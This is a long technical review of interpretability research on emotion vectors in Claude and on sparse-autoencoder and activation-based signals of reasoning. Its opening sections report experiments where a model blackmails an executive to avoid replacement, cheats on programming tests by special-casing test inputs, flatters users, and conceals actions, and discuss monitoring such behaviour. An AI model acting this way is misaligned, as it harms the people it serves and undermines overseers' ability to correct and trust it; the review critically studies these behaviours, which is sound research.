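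For the steering test, the researchers added a vector while the model read half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. "Blissful" raised the model's preference for the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had tracked preferences in the unsteered model. This correlation is a stronger result than either shift alone, because measurements from the unsteered model predicted the effects of steering.

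However, the preference test used very large pushes, with a strength of 0.5 times the typical length of an activation. At 0.3, the "blissful" vector led the model to describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the description was about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misreading the options it was choosing between. The results are also better evidence about pleasantness than about 35 separate emotions, because a language model's pleasantness rating for each emotion word largely predicted how that word's vector related to preference (r = 0.76).

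### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on misbehaviour used much smaller pushes, at most 0.1. In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge, Kyle, is having an affair. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises this as a test too often to blackmail anyone, so the researchers used an earlier snapshot.

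The reward-hacking test gives the model programming tasks whose requirements it can't legitimately meet. In one, it must sum a list of numbers faster than Python allows. The lists in the tests have evenly spaced entries, so a model can pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula, but the program gives wrong answers on other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed Kyle in one scenario and how often it cheated on the list task.

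| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" (+0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" (−0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" (+0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" (−0.05) | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. With the "calm" vector, cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. It is less clear how far the 22% blackmail baseline generalises, because the paper reports it for this scenario, while Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports it for a suite of similar ones.

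The results for other vectors suggest that not just any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither steering in itself nor a negative emotion is enough to increase it. Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025. Above that, the rate fell because Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Steering strongly away from "calm" often had the same outcome. The blackmail rate can therefore fall while behaviour gets worse, so the 0% figures are more informative because the researchers also read the transcripts. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then showed few moral reservations.

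Another worry is that the "desperate" vector works through vocabulary. It makes words such as "urgent" more likely, and a model that has written frantic reasoning may go on to act on it. That could explain some of the blackmail, since the steered transcripts do become frantic. It explains the cheating poorly, because in the example the researchers give, the model cheats under "desperate" steering while its reasoning stays composed, so someone reading only the text would have no warning. Steering away from "calm" also produces cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." that would alert a reader.

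The researchers tested sycophancy with conversations in which users make implausible claims or push back on the model's answers. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with "loving" at +0.1 it called the paintings a "profound gift". Steering towards "calm" nearly eliminated cheating but increased sycophancy, so it would not be a simple safety fix.

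### An emotion for each token

The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at the current token, whoever it belongs to, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. In one transcript from the blackmail test, the "desperate" score first jumps when the model reads an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private. It rises again when Alex considers its own options, and drops once Alex moves on to routine email.

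Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion scores at the end of the user's message with scores at the colon before the reply, using eight messages where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.11. The colon scores predicted the emotional content of the reply better (r = 0.87) than the scores from the user's message did (r = 0.59). In stories about two people with different emotions, a later "her" reactivated the emotion of the person it referred to. The researchers also found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. These directions worked the same way when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with other names, so neither set is specific to the assistant.

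The researchers also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character has one of 15 emotions and may express it, hide it or talk about something else. The classifier identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of held-out examples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the top-scoring passages had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

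A related set of "deflection" vectors came from characters who hide what they feel. They were active when, for example, someone said "I am not angry" in a situation that would make most people angry. Steering with them made characters deny their emotions but had little or no effect on blackmail. If the vector for hidden anger had represented anger building up inside the assistant, strong enough steering with it should have increased blackmail.

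None of this rules out a lasting state in another form. The model could retrieve the relevant information from the KV cache when needed, or represent the state in a way that no single direction captures. In people, emotions usually persist, so someone who has just had terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Claude's consistency over a conversation may instead come from recomputing a similar emotion at each token. If the vectors are used as an alarm, a high "desperate" score could come from the assistant, the user or a character in a story.

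### Representing, acting and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues claim that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour in ways that resemble how emotions influence people. They call this combination "functional emotions". They don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they say their work does not address whether it could.

The evidence that the model represents emotion concepts is strong, especially the tests with implied emotions and painkiller doses. The evidence that these representations influence behaviour is also good, but it mostly comes from experiments that steer the model with the vectors. For the unsteered model, researchers compared six versions of the blackmail prompt, with fifty runs each, and found higher "desperate" scores on the versions that led to more misbehaviour. Six prompts are few, and they could differ in other ways that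 matter. The drop in blackmail from 22% to 0% when researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector is suggestive, but besides removing desperation, subtraction pushes the model towards the opposite, which could prevent blackmail even if desperation had not caused it.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions, and that the two correlate because people describe situations in emotional language. On this view, the "desperate" vector represents something like "an agent that is running out of options", and the model completes the pattern by taking extreme measures. Steering would work under either interpretation.

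The stories for all 171 emotions use the same 100 topics, which partly addresses this objection, since an eviction notice appears in calm stories as well as desperate ones. But Claude filled in the details, and it made the desperate characters' circumstances worse. In a story about finding a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop, for instance, the desperate character's rent cheque has bounced and his phone is cut off. Stories with identical events and different reactions would separate the two interpretations better.

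Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. While that model was trying to prove an unprovable statement, its "desperate" score rose, then fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as it presented the incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain as an emotion, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right. A better point is that the relation between emotion and misbehaviour changes with the task. In tests of destructive actions, positive emotion vectors made the model more destructive and negative ones made it more careful. A vector for a perfectionist personality, which is not an emotion, also made it more careful.

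Another part of Peiris's argument depends on the mistaken claim that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. In the original experiment, cheating rose sharply while the tone stayed composed.

Anthropic had used other tools to analyse episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during those episodes. If their activation did not change while representations of concealment were active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. That would be important for safety, but it wouldn't settle what the "desperate" vector represents when it is active.

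### Do other models have them?

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied the same extraction method to Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model not trained as an assistant. He used 205,200 new stories written by Claude and tested how the vectors are arranged, but did not use them to steer the model.

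In both models, the main axis of variation runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounts for about 27% of the variation. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness is 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. The second axis tracks arousal, or how intense an emotion is, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.67. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the result in Gemma depends on using all 171 emotions and on the choice of layer.

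The replication makes it less likely that the arrangement is peculiar to Claude or to assistant training. But the arrangement itself proves little, because much of it is present before the model's first layer. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on the starting vectors Gemma assigns to tokens, the similarities between emotions already closely resembled those in the later layer, and the correlation with pleasantness was 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and described the arrangement as a sanity check.

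Hollowell also looked at where Gemma's vectors peak in ordinary documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", so the top token is a poor guide to what a vector has detected. The vectors are not meaningless, because random directions peaked on such tokens even more often and whole passages usually suited the emotion, although the top passages for "desperate" included a patent for a combustion engine.

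Several other studies find a similar arrangement. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports axes for pleasantness and arousal in three more open models, using distances between activations instead of directions. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 21 emotions in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In five of the six model families, the pattern of similarities between emotions was much the same, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The similar models included a Qwen and a Llama model that behave very differently on tests of compliance, so models can represent emotions similarly without behaving alike. Jeong also found that changing extraction details, such as the token and layer used, could reduce the agreement between two sets of vectors from the same model to about 0.02. Two studies of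 the same model could therefore get different results only because they extracted the vectors differently.

The effects of steering are less consistent. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that steering 25 models with a pain vector shifted what they said about themselves in a similar order, from calm to lonely and hurting to desperate, until their output became repetitive or nonsensical. But this is evidence about expression, and the claim about functional emotions depends on actions. *Under Pressure* (2026) is more relevant because it tested whether small models would take a shortcut. In a 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 52% to 59%, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 45%. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, both effects were reversed. Both results are weak evidence because the test used only four prompts.

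*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) tested steering in an AI agent on hacking challenges, and its results show how small samples can mislead. Steering towards "calm" appeared to improve the score by 6.4 percentage points in the first run, but the gain was only 2.1 points after ten runs. Steering towards "desperate" gave a gain of 2.0 points after ten runs, even though the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. The uncertainty ranges for both ten-run gains included zero. Success at hacking is a different outcome from blackmail or cheating, so these results don't contradict those for Claude, but they don't suggest that calm and desperation have opposite effects on an agent's work in general.

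## Sparse features and latent variables proposed for reasoning

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotions and then looked for a direction for each. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into thousands of components without any labels, and researchers then look for components they recognise. This is attractive for studying reasoning, which has no agreed list of parts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the result as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers still have to label the components, and most of the disagreement about "reasoning features" is over whether those labels are right.

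### How a sparse autoencoder works

Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they manage this by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few concepts at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. For an activation x, it computes

- encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
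- decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than x, and most of its entries are zero. Each entry is a feature, and its value is how active that feature is. The function σ turns negative values into zero. Each feature has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec, and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activity. Training minimises

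‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σf

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalizes feature activity, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few features. A top-K autoencoder omits this penalty and keeps only the K most active features.

Suppose there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total activity of 7, or 5 of the third direction alone. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty on total activity is lower for the single feature. A top-K autoencoder with K = 1 can reach the same answer by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5, and keeping only the 5. The penalty also shrinks the values of the features that remain in use. With λ = 1, it lowers the best value for the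 third feature from 5 to 4.5.

A feature initially has a number but no name. To name it, researchers read the passages where it is most active, check which next words it makes more likely, and decide what these have in common. They often use a language model to read the passages.

A name that fits the passages that activate a feature is weak evidence that the feature is a real component of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about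 71% of the variance. The fourth, a top-K design, recovered 43%. Five of the paper's six authors had also worked on ReasonScore, a method for finding reasoning features with a sparse autoencoder.

### The direction that switches modes

Hong and colleagues computed their "linear reasoning features" as differences of means, one per layer, rather than with an autoencoder. They claim that these features switch a model between reasoning and memorising.

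The labels are a problem for this claim. GPT-4o's rating rubric adds 0.5 if a question contains numbers and 0.3 for each calculation step. Questions above 0.5 counted as reasoning, so a number and one calculation were enough. One of the rubric's examples is a legal problem described as requiring multi-step reasoning, but its score of 0.35 would classify it as recall. The correlation of 0.84 between the ratings and the direction is therefore partly a correlation with arithmetic. Human ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's, but the human raters were three of the paper's authors using the same rubric.

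Hong and colleagues steered the models by adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on recall questions, with the strength tuned on separate validation questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. Gemma 2's accuracy on recall questions from the exam set rose from 37.5% to 50.1%. Because the researchers chose whether to add or subtract the direction for each type of question, the gains show that steering can help on both types, but not that the model had been in the wrong mode.

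Adding and subtracting the direction on the same questions is more informative. Subtracting it hurt performance on the altered maths problems but steadily improved recall, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do. The direction could still be one for arithmetic, if it encouraged the model to work through questions that it should simply answer. The models were also limited to 200 tokens, so subtracting the direction may have helped on recall questions by letting more answers finish.

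### ReasonScore and its ten words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Their autoencoder splits each activation of 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, about 85 of which are active at a time.

They first compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with ordinary solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the reasoning. These express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" do. ReasonScore then rates each feature by how far its activity concentrates around these words:

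ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. Each share is the feature's activity divided by the total activity of all features in that text. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all ten. A feature with 0.5% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere would score 0.004 if it responded evenly, but −0.001 if it responded to only one word. The researchers read passages for the 200 top-scoring features and judged that 46 of the features reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

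This procedure would find features for hesitant language even if they played no role in reasoning. The window and the evenness factor rule out features that detect a single word, but a feature for the general style of thinking aloud would still score very well.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this concern on several autoencoders, including the one built for ReasonScore. They picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, then inserted a few tokens or phrases strongly associated with each feature into the web text. When the features were chosen using maths reasoning, 77 of the 100 became more active, 46 of them strongly; when they were chosen using more general questions, 59 did, 25 of them strongly.

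They then examined 20 of the remaining features from each set. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, guessed what each feature detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would stop activating. None of the 40 features passed, and neither did any of the 248 features examined across all the models in the main analysis. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down".

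This is strong evidence against naming a feature "reasoning" just because it separates two kinds of text. It is less conclusive about ReasonScore, because Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by a different measure, which may have left out ReasonScore's 46 features. The test is also strict, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and perhaps few features for any concept would survive that. Running the same search on features with a well-established meaning would show how often it rejects good ones.

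Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. Suppose reasoning text always produces a component of size 3 along one direction, for a cue such as "wait", and another component of size 3 spread over 100 directions that vary with the wording and the steps. Each of those 100 directions typically gets about 0.3. With λ = 1, the autoencoder subtracts 0.5 from the size of every entry and sets entries smaller than 0.5 to zero. The cue's entry falls to 2.5, while about nine in ten of the others become zero. But the argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is the point in dispute.

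Steering could show that the features do more than detect style. Galichin and colleagues steered the model by amplifying features while it worked on three benchmarks, and took the majority answer from four attempts. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
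| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |

According to the paper's summary, amplifying these features raises performance by 2.2% and lengthens reasoning by 20.5%. Both figures are for MATH-500, but the 2.2% gain came from feature 4395 and the 20.5% increase in length came from feature 16778, which raised performance by only 0.8 points. The largest gain on any benchmark came from feature 61104, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty, and amplifying it shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks. So the results don't support the simple explanation that the features improve performance by making the model think for longer.

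The gains are also small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is four problems. Nine of the ten features tested on all three benchmarks were chosen because they had already done well on MATH-500, which inflates the gains on that benchmark. When Ma and colleagues amplified three candidate features in a different model, none improved accuracy, and one reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%.

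Without a comparison with randomly chosen features, we can't tell from these gains whether ReasonScore selects better features to amplify than random selection would, if bad features could be discarded in both cases. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) made such a comparison when steering a feature for conversational surprise in the same Llama model, using random features that were conversational and others that were not.

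Galichin and colleagues' best argument that the features reflect more than vocabulary is that the features appear to be missing from Llama 3.1 8B, the base model before reasoning training. They trained an autoencoder on the base model, then adapted it to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the autoencoder at that stage had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). Of the 46 features, none were present at the start or after adapting to the model alone, and 4% were present after adapting to the text alone. After adapting to both, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which came first.

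If the features only detected "perhaps", the base model should have had them too. But switching both also brings the autoencoder closest to the conditions in which Galichin and colleagues first found the 46 features, and features unrelated to reasoning might reappear at a similar rate. They don't report that rate. The features might also track a writing style the model learned in training. I think style is the likelier explanation for most of them, though the steering results don't rule out that a few affect how well the model solves problems.

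### Comparing thinking with not thinking

A more direct approach is to give one model the same problems with and without written reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In Thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before the solution, while in NoThinking mode the researchers keep the reasoning section empty, so the model writes the solution immediately.

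Cheng and colleagues trained a separate top-K autoencoder for each mode and took the 20 features with the most total activity in each. The mean activation was about 9.0 in Thinking mode and 11.7 in NoThinking mode, and the maximum was about 75 and 60, respectively. They conclude that thinking relies on a few strongly active features and that answering directly uses a more diffuse pattern.

The statistics can't support this conclusion, because the two autoencoders learned different features on different scales. Doubling a feature's activity and halving the length of its direction produces the same reconstructed activation, so a value of 75 in one autoencoder need not be more intense than a value of 60 in the other. Both autoencoders also keep exactly 20 features per token, so the two modes are equally sparse by design.

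The figures also describe very few features. In Thinking mode, the maximum of 75 matches the average activity of feature 4416, and the next most active feature averages about 53. Together, these two supply about 70% of the total activity of 180 (a mean of 9.0 over 20 features). In NoThinking mode, the maximum matches feature 10770, which responds mainly to the code for typesetting mathematics. The contrast between modes may therefore reflect the kind of text the model is writing, since written reasoning is mostly prose and direct solutions contain more formulas. Running both kinds of text through one shared autoencoder would at least put the numbers on the same scale.

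Cheng and colleagues also report that Thinking mode relies on the same feature at every difficulty, while NoThinking mode adapts. Feature 10770 accounts for 37% of the 100 strongest activations in NoThinking mode on easy problems and 100% on hard ones. But the easy set has 40 problems and the hard set has 503. The 100 strongest activations from a larger pool are more extreme, so the feature with the highest peaks will tend to fill the list even if difficulty has no effect.

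When the researchers suppressed the three most active Thinking features one at a time, the model wrote up to 454% more text, repeated itself, and almost never put its final answer in the required box. They interpret this as a sign that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features. But a model stuck in a loop would also never reach its final answer, and suppressing any feature this active might cause a loop. Suppressing equally active features unrelated to reasoning would test whether it does.

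### UniCog and the surrogate's reading of the text

*UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious of these claims. It describes a "latent mind space" in which different cognitive abilities have their own signatures, and it reports results for six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

UniCog is a latent-variable model, which explains what we observe by something hidden. The hidden variable Z is the latent mind, and the observed variable X is supposed to be the activations behind a sentence of a solution:

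Z ~ p(Z), then X ~ p(X | Z)

Two small networks do the work, both built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. One reads a sentence and estimates Z as a list of 14,336 numbers, of which it keeps the 512 largest and sets the rest to zero. The other receives Z and tries to reproduce the sentence. The researchers trained them on about 860,000 maths solutions, split into sentences, to maximise

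E[log p(X | Z)] − KL(q(Z | X) ‖ p(Z))

Here q is the first network's estimate of Z. The first term rewards reproducing the sentence. The second term penalises estimates far from the starting assumption p(Z), which is centred on zero. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

UniCog analyzes the sentences that models output instead of their activations. Liu and colleagues argue that activations are too hard to model directly, and they use X to refer to both the activations and the sentences that replace them. Outsiders can't access GPT-4o's activations, but UniCog doesn't use the open models' activations either. It would assign the same latent mind to GPT-4o and to a student who copied its solution word for word, so its findings are about how a small model encodes text.

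Liu and colleagues ran the models on maths problems rewritten by, for example, paraphrasing them, removing a condition or asking for the reasoning in reverse, and treated each type of rewrite as a separate ability. Solutions to any two variants shared 82–97% of their active dimensions, which the researchers call a shared reasoning core. Random sets of 512 dimensions would share 3.57%, and the overlap with Wikipedia text was 53.3%. But the variants are rewrites of the same problems, so their solutions probably share names, quantities and phrasing, and one would expect any encoder of text to show a large overlap between them.

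The unshared dimensions identified the variant with a precision of 0.72, well above the one in eight expected from guessing if the eight variants were equally common. But a solution to a problem with a missing condition may well mention that information is missing, so counting the solution's words might identify the variant as precisely.

Activity was 1.1 to 2.0 times stronger in wrong answers than in right ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise in faulty reasoning. The training objective suggests a simpler explanation. If q and p have the same spread of 0.01, as the paper's notation implies, the penalty is 5,000 times the squared length of the estimate. Strong activity is then heavily penalized, so it should appear mainly in sentences that are hard to reproduce without it. Wrong solutions probably contain more odd sentences, which would be harder to reproduce. The same explanation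 would cover the finding that problems with a missing condition produced the strongest activity, since discussions of unsolvable problems would be unusual for a network trained on ordinary solutions. This measure differs from the length of a model's own activation vector, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues use to gauge reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that correct reasoning tends to be shorter than incorrect reasoning in several models. Liu and colleagues compared solutions of similar length and still found stronger activity in the wrong ones, so length does not fully explain the difference in activity.

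The signal has some practical use. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and held a vote in which solutions with weaker activity counted for more. Compared with a single attempt, the vote raised average accuracy across four maths benchmarks by up to 7.5 points, from 46.0% to 53.5% for GPT-4o. Compared with the best alternative way of choosing among several solutions, the gain was 2.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.7 to 0.9 for the three other models tested. Most of the 2.1 points comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. One of the rival methods gave more weight to longer solutions, when shorter ones may deserve more.

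To justify the surrogate, Liu and colleagues compared its next-token predictions with those of Qwen3-8B, an open model about sixteen times larger. The KL divergence was 1.61 on one maths benchmark and 1.57 on another, which they call quite low. They don't state the units or the direction. If the figure is in natural-log units and averages over Qwen3's predictions, the surrogate typically gives a token about a fifth of the probability that Qwen3 gives it, since e^1.6 is about 5. That is a sizeable gap, though it might still be good for such a small model. Judging that would require a reference point, such as the divergence between Qwen3-8B and an ordinary Qwen2.5-0.5B.

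They also report that the surrogate closely reproduces the six models' solutions, but it reproduces each sentence using Z, which the first network computed from that same sentence. The result shows that Z keeps enough information to reconstruct the sentence, but it is little evidence of whether the surrogate would have written the sentence without that information.

Even if the divergence were zero, the surrogate's activations could still differ from Qwen3's, because two models can produce the same output through different computations, as two sorting programs can. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are open, so researchers could record the models' own activations as the models write these solutions. They could then check whether UniCog's dimensions predict anything in those activations that a simpler summary of the text does not.

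## Size, movement and spectrum of activations during reasoning

UniCog's measure of activity comes from a small model that processes finished text. Other researchers measure properties of the reasoning model's own activations, such as the length of the vectors, how far they move between tokens, or how attention links the tokens. Most of these measures need no trained classifier, so they avoid the problem of naming features, which sparse autoencoders have. However, problems that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, to get longer answers and to increase the model's uncertainty, and any of these could raise a given measure.

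### Vector length

The length (or norm) of an activation h is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose the length of a model's activation vector as a signal of how intensely the model is reasoning. They assume that the average activation during written reasoning is the sum of a base part, which direct answers share, and a reasoning part at right angles to it. In the late layers they measured, the base part had a length of about 186 and the reasoning part about 117. By Pythagoras, the total length is √(186² + 117²) ≈ 220, which is 18% longer than the base part alone.

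From this they prove that the total rise in a sparse autoencoder's reasoning features lies roughly between √Δ and √k × √Δ, where Δ is the increase in squared length and k is the number of active reasoning features. With 25 active features, the upper limit is five times the lower one. More importantly, the proof uses nothing specific to reasoning, so if writing in French added a component at right angles to the base, the same proof would make vector length a measure of French.

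To find reasoning features, the researchers compared responses with and without written reasoning and selected the features that became most active when reasoning was present. In the Qwen3 models, the activity of these features and the length of the activation vectors both rose sharply in roughly the last quarter of layers. Across the layers of four models, the rank correlation between feature activity and vector length was 0.84 to 0.88. But every layer adds to the residual stream, so vectors tend to get longer with depth whatever the model is doing. Layer number might correlate with feature activity just as well.

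Comparing the two kinds of response at the same layer avoids this problem. In layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, vectors were longer during written reasoning than during direct answers. But in a late layer of the same model, many of the longest vectors belonged to words such as "if", "so" and "but", which are common in written reasoning. The difference in length could therefore be due to vocabulary. Comparing the same words in both kinds of text would test this. Zhang and colleagues accept that factors unrelated to reasoning can also make a token's vector long.

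They also tested whether models depend on the long vectors. In the last quarter of layers, they shrank the longest vectors to a tenth of their length, and compared this with shrinking the same share of randomly chosen vectors. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy when they shrank about 1% of the vectors in each of these layers.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | Longest vectors shrunk | Random vectors shrunk |
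|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 66.3% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.1% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.8% | 11.4% | 46.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 73.6% | 50.9% | 60.2% |

The longest vectors clearly matter more than random ones, but not only for reasoning, since accuracy also fell steeply on MMLU-Pro, which the paper classes as a knowledge benchmark. In a sample answer, shrinking the longest vectors made the model break off into fragments in several languages, so the intervention may damage its ability to write coherent text. The random control also removes too little. Shrinking a vector of length 200 to a tenth removes 180, while shrinking one of length 100 to a tenth removes only 90. A fairer control would remove the same amount from the random vectors as from the longest ones.

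Zhang and colleagues then used vector length to improve answers, for example by running a layer again when the length peaked or by choosing the candidate answer with the highest total. Their three methods raised accuracy by an average of 4.5% in relative terms. But on a set of factual questions, all three lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy, from 28.8% to between 25% and 27%. They suggest that the model overanalyses facts it should recall.

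The total over a whole response is also a poor measure of intensity, because it grows with every token and so mixes difficulty with the amount of text. It was two to three times higher on AIME and GPQA than on school maths, which the paper attributes to longer chains of reasoning. The average per token is a better candidate, but it still has the vocabulary problem.

### Movement between tokens and layers

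Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how much activations change as a model writes. Let h(t, l) be the activation for token t at layer l. They compute two distances:

- change over time: T(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖
- change across layers: C(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖

Their score, StALT, averages the first distance and uses the second to decide which layers count most:

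- weight: w(t, l) = e^C(t, l) / Σ e^C(t, k), summing over all layers k
- StALT = the average over tokens of Σ w(t, l) × T(t, l), summing over all layers l

For example, suppose a model has two layers, and from one token to the next the activation moves by 10 in the first layer and 30 in the second. If the first layer changes the new token's activation by 2 and the second by 5, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. The score for this step is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 30 = 29.

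In practice, the exponential concentrates the weighting on the layer with the largest change. Using only that layer gave the same AUROC to three decimal places in all ten combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers checked. StALT therefore amounts to finding the layer that changes the current token's activation most and measuring how far the activation at that layer has moved since the previous token.

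Furuya and Tanimura found that correct solutions from reasoning models tend to have higher StALT scores than incorrect ones, especially on maths and science. Length could also predict correctness, since correct solutions tend to be shorter. The first figure in each table cell is StALT's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect solutions, and the second is the AUROC from predicting that solutions with fewer tokens are more likely to be correct.

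| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro, science subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.73 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.73 |

Across five test sets and three Qwen3 models, StALT did better than the token count in nine comparisons, tied in four and did worse in two. It did worse in all ten comparisons for the other two reasoning models. The researchers first noticed the pattern in a Qwen3 model, so the results from the other two models are a fairer guide to how well it generalises.

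When Qwen3-4B's solutions to MATH-500 were grouped by length, StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This suggests that StALT isn't only a measure of length, at least for that model and benchmark.

The results suggest that StALT doesn't just measure vector length, even though two long vectors are further apart than two short ones at the same angle. When the researchers used cosine similarity, which ignores length, the AUROC for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K was 0.17. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. But a score with an AUROC of 0.17 usually ranks cases in the wrong order, and reversing it gives 0.83, against 0.84 for StALT. Changes in direction alone are therefore almost as informative as StALT on that benchmark.

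Problem difficulty is harder to rule out. The AUROC compares correct solutions to some problems with incorrect solutions to others, so a score that only measured how easy each problem is would also do well. The score already helps predict correctness from the first quarter of the tokens, as it would if the model processed easy problems differently from the start. The researchers ran each benchmark five times, so comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would be a useful check.

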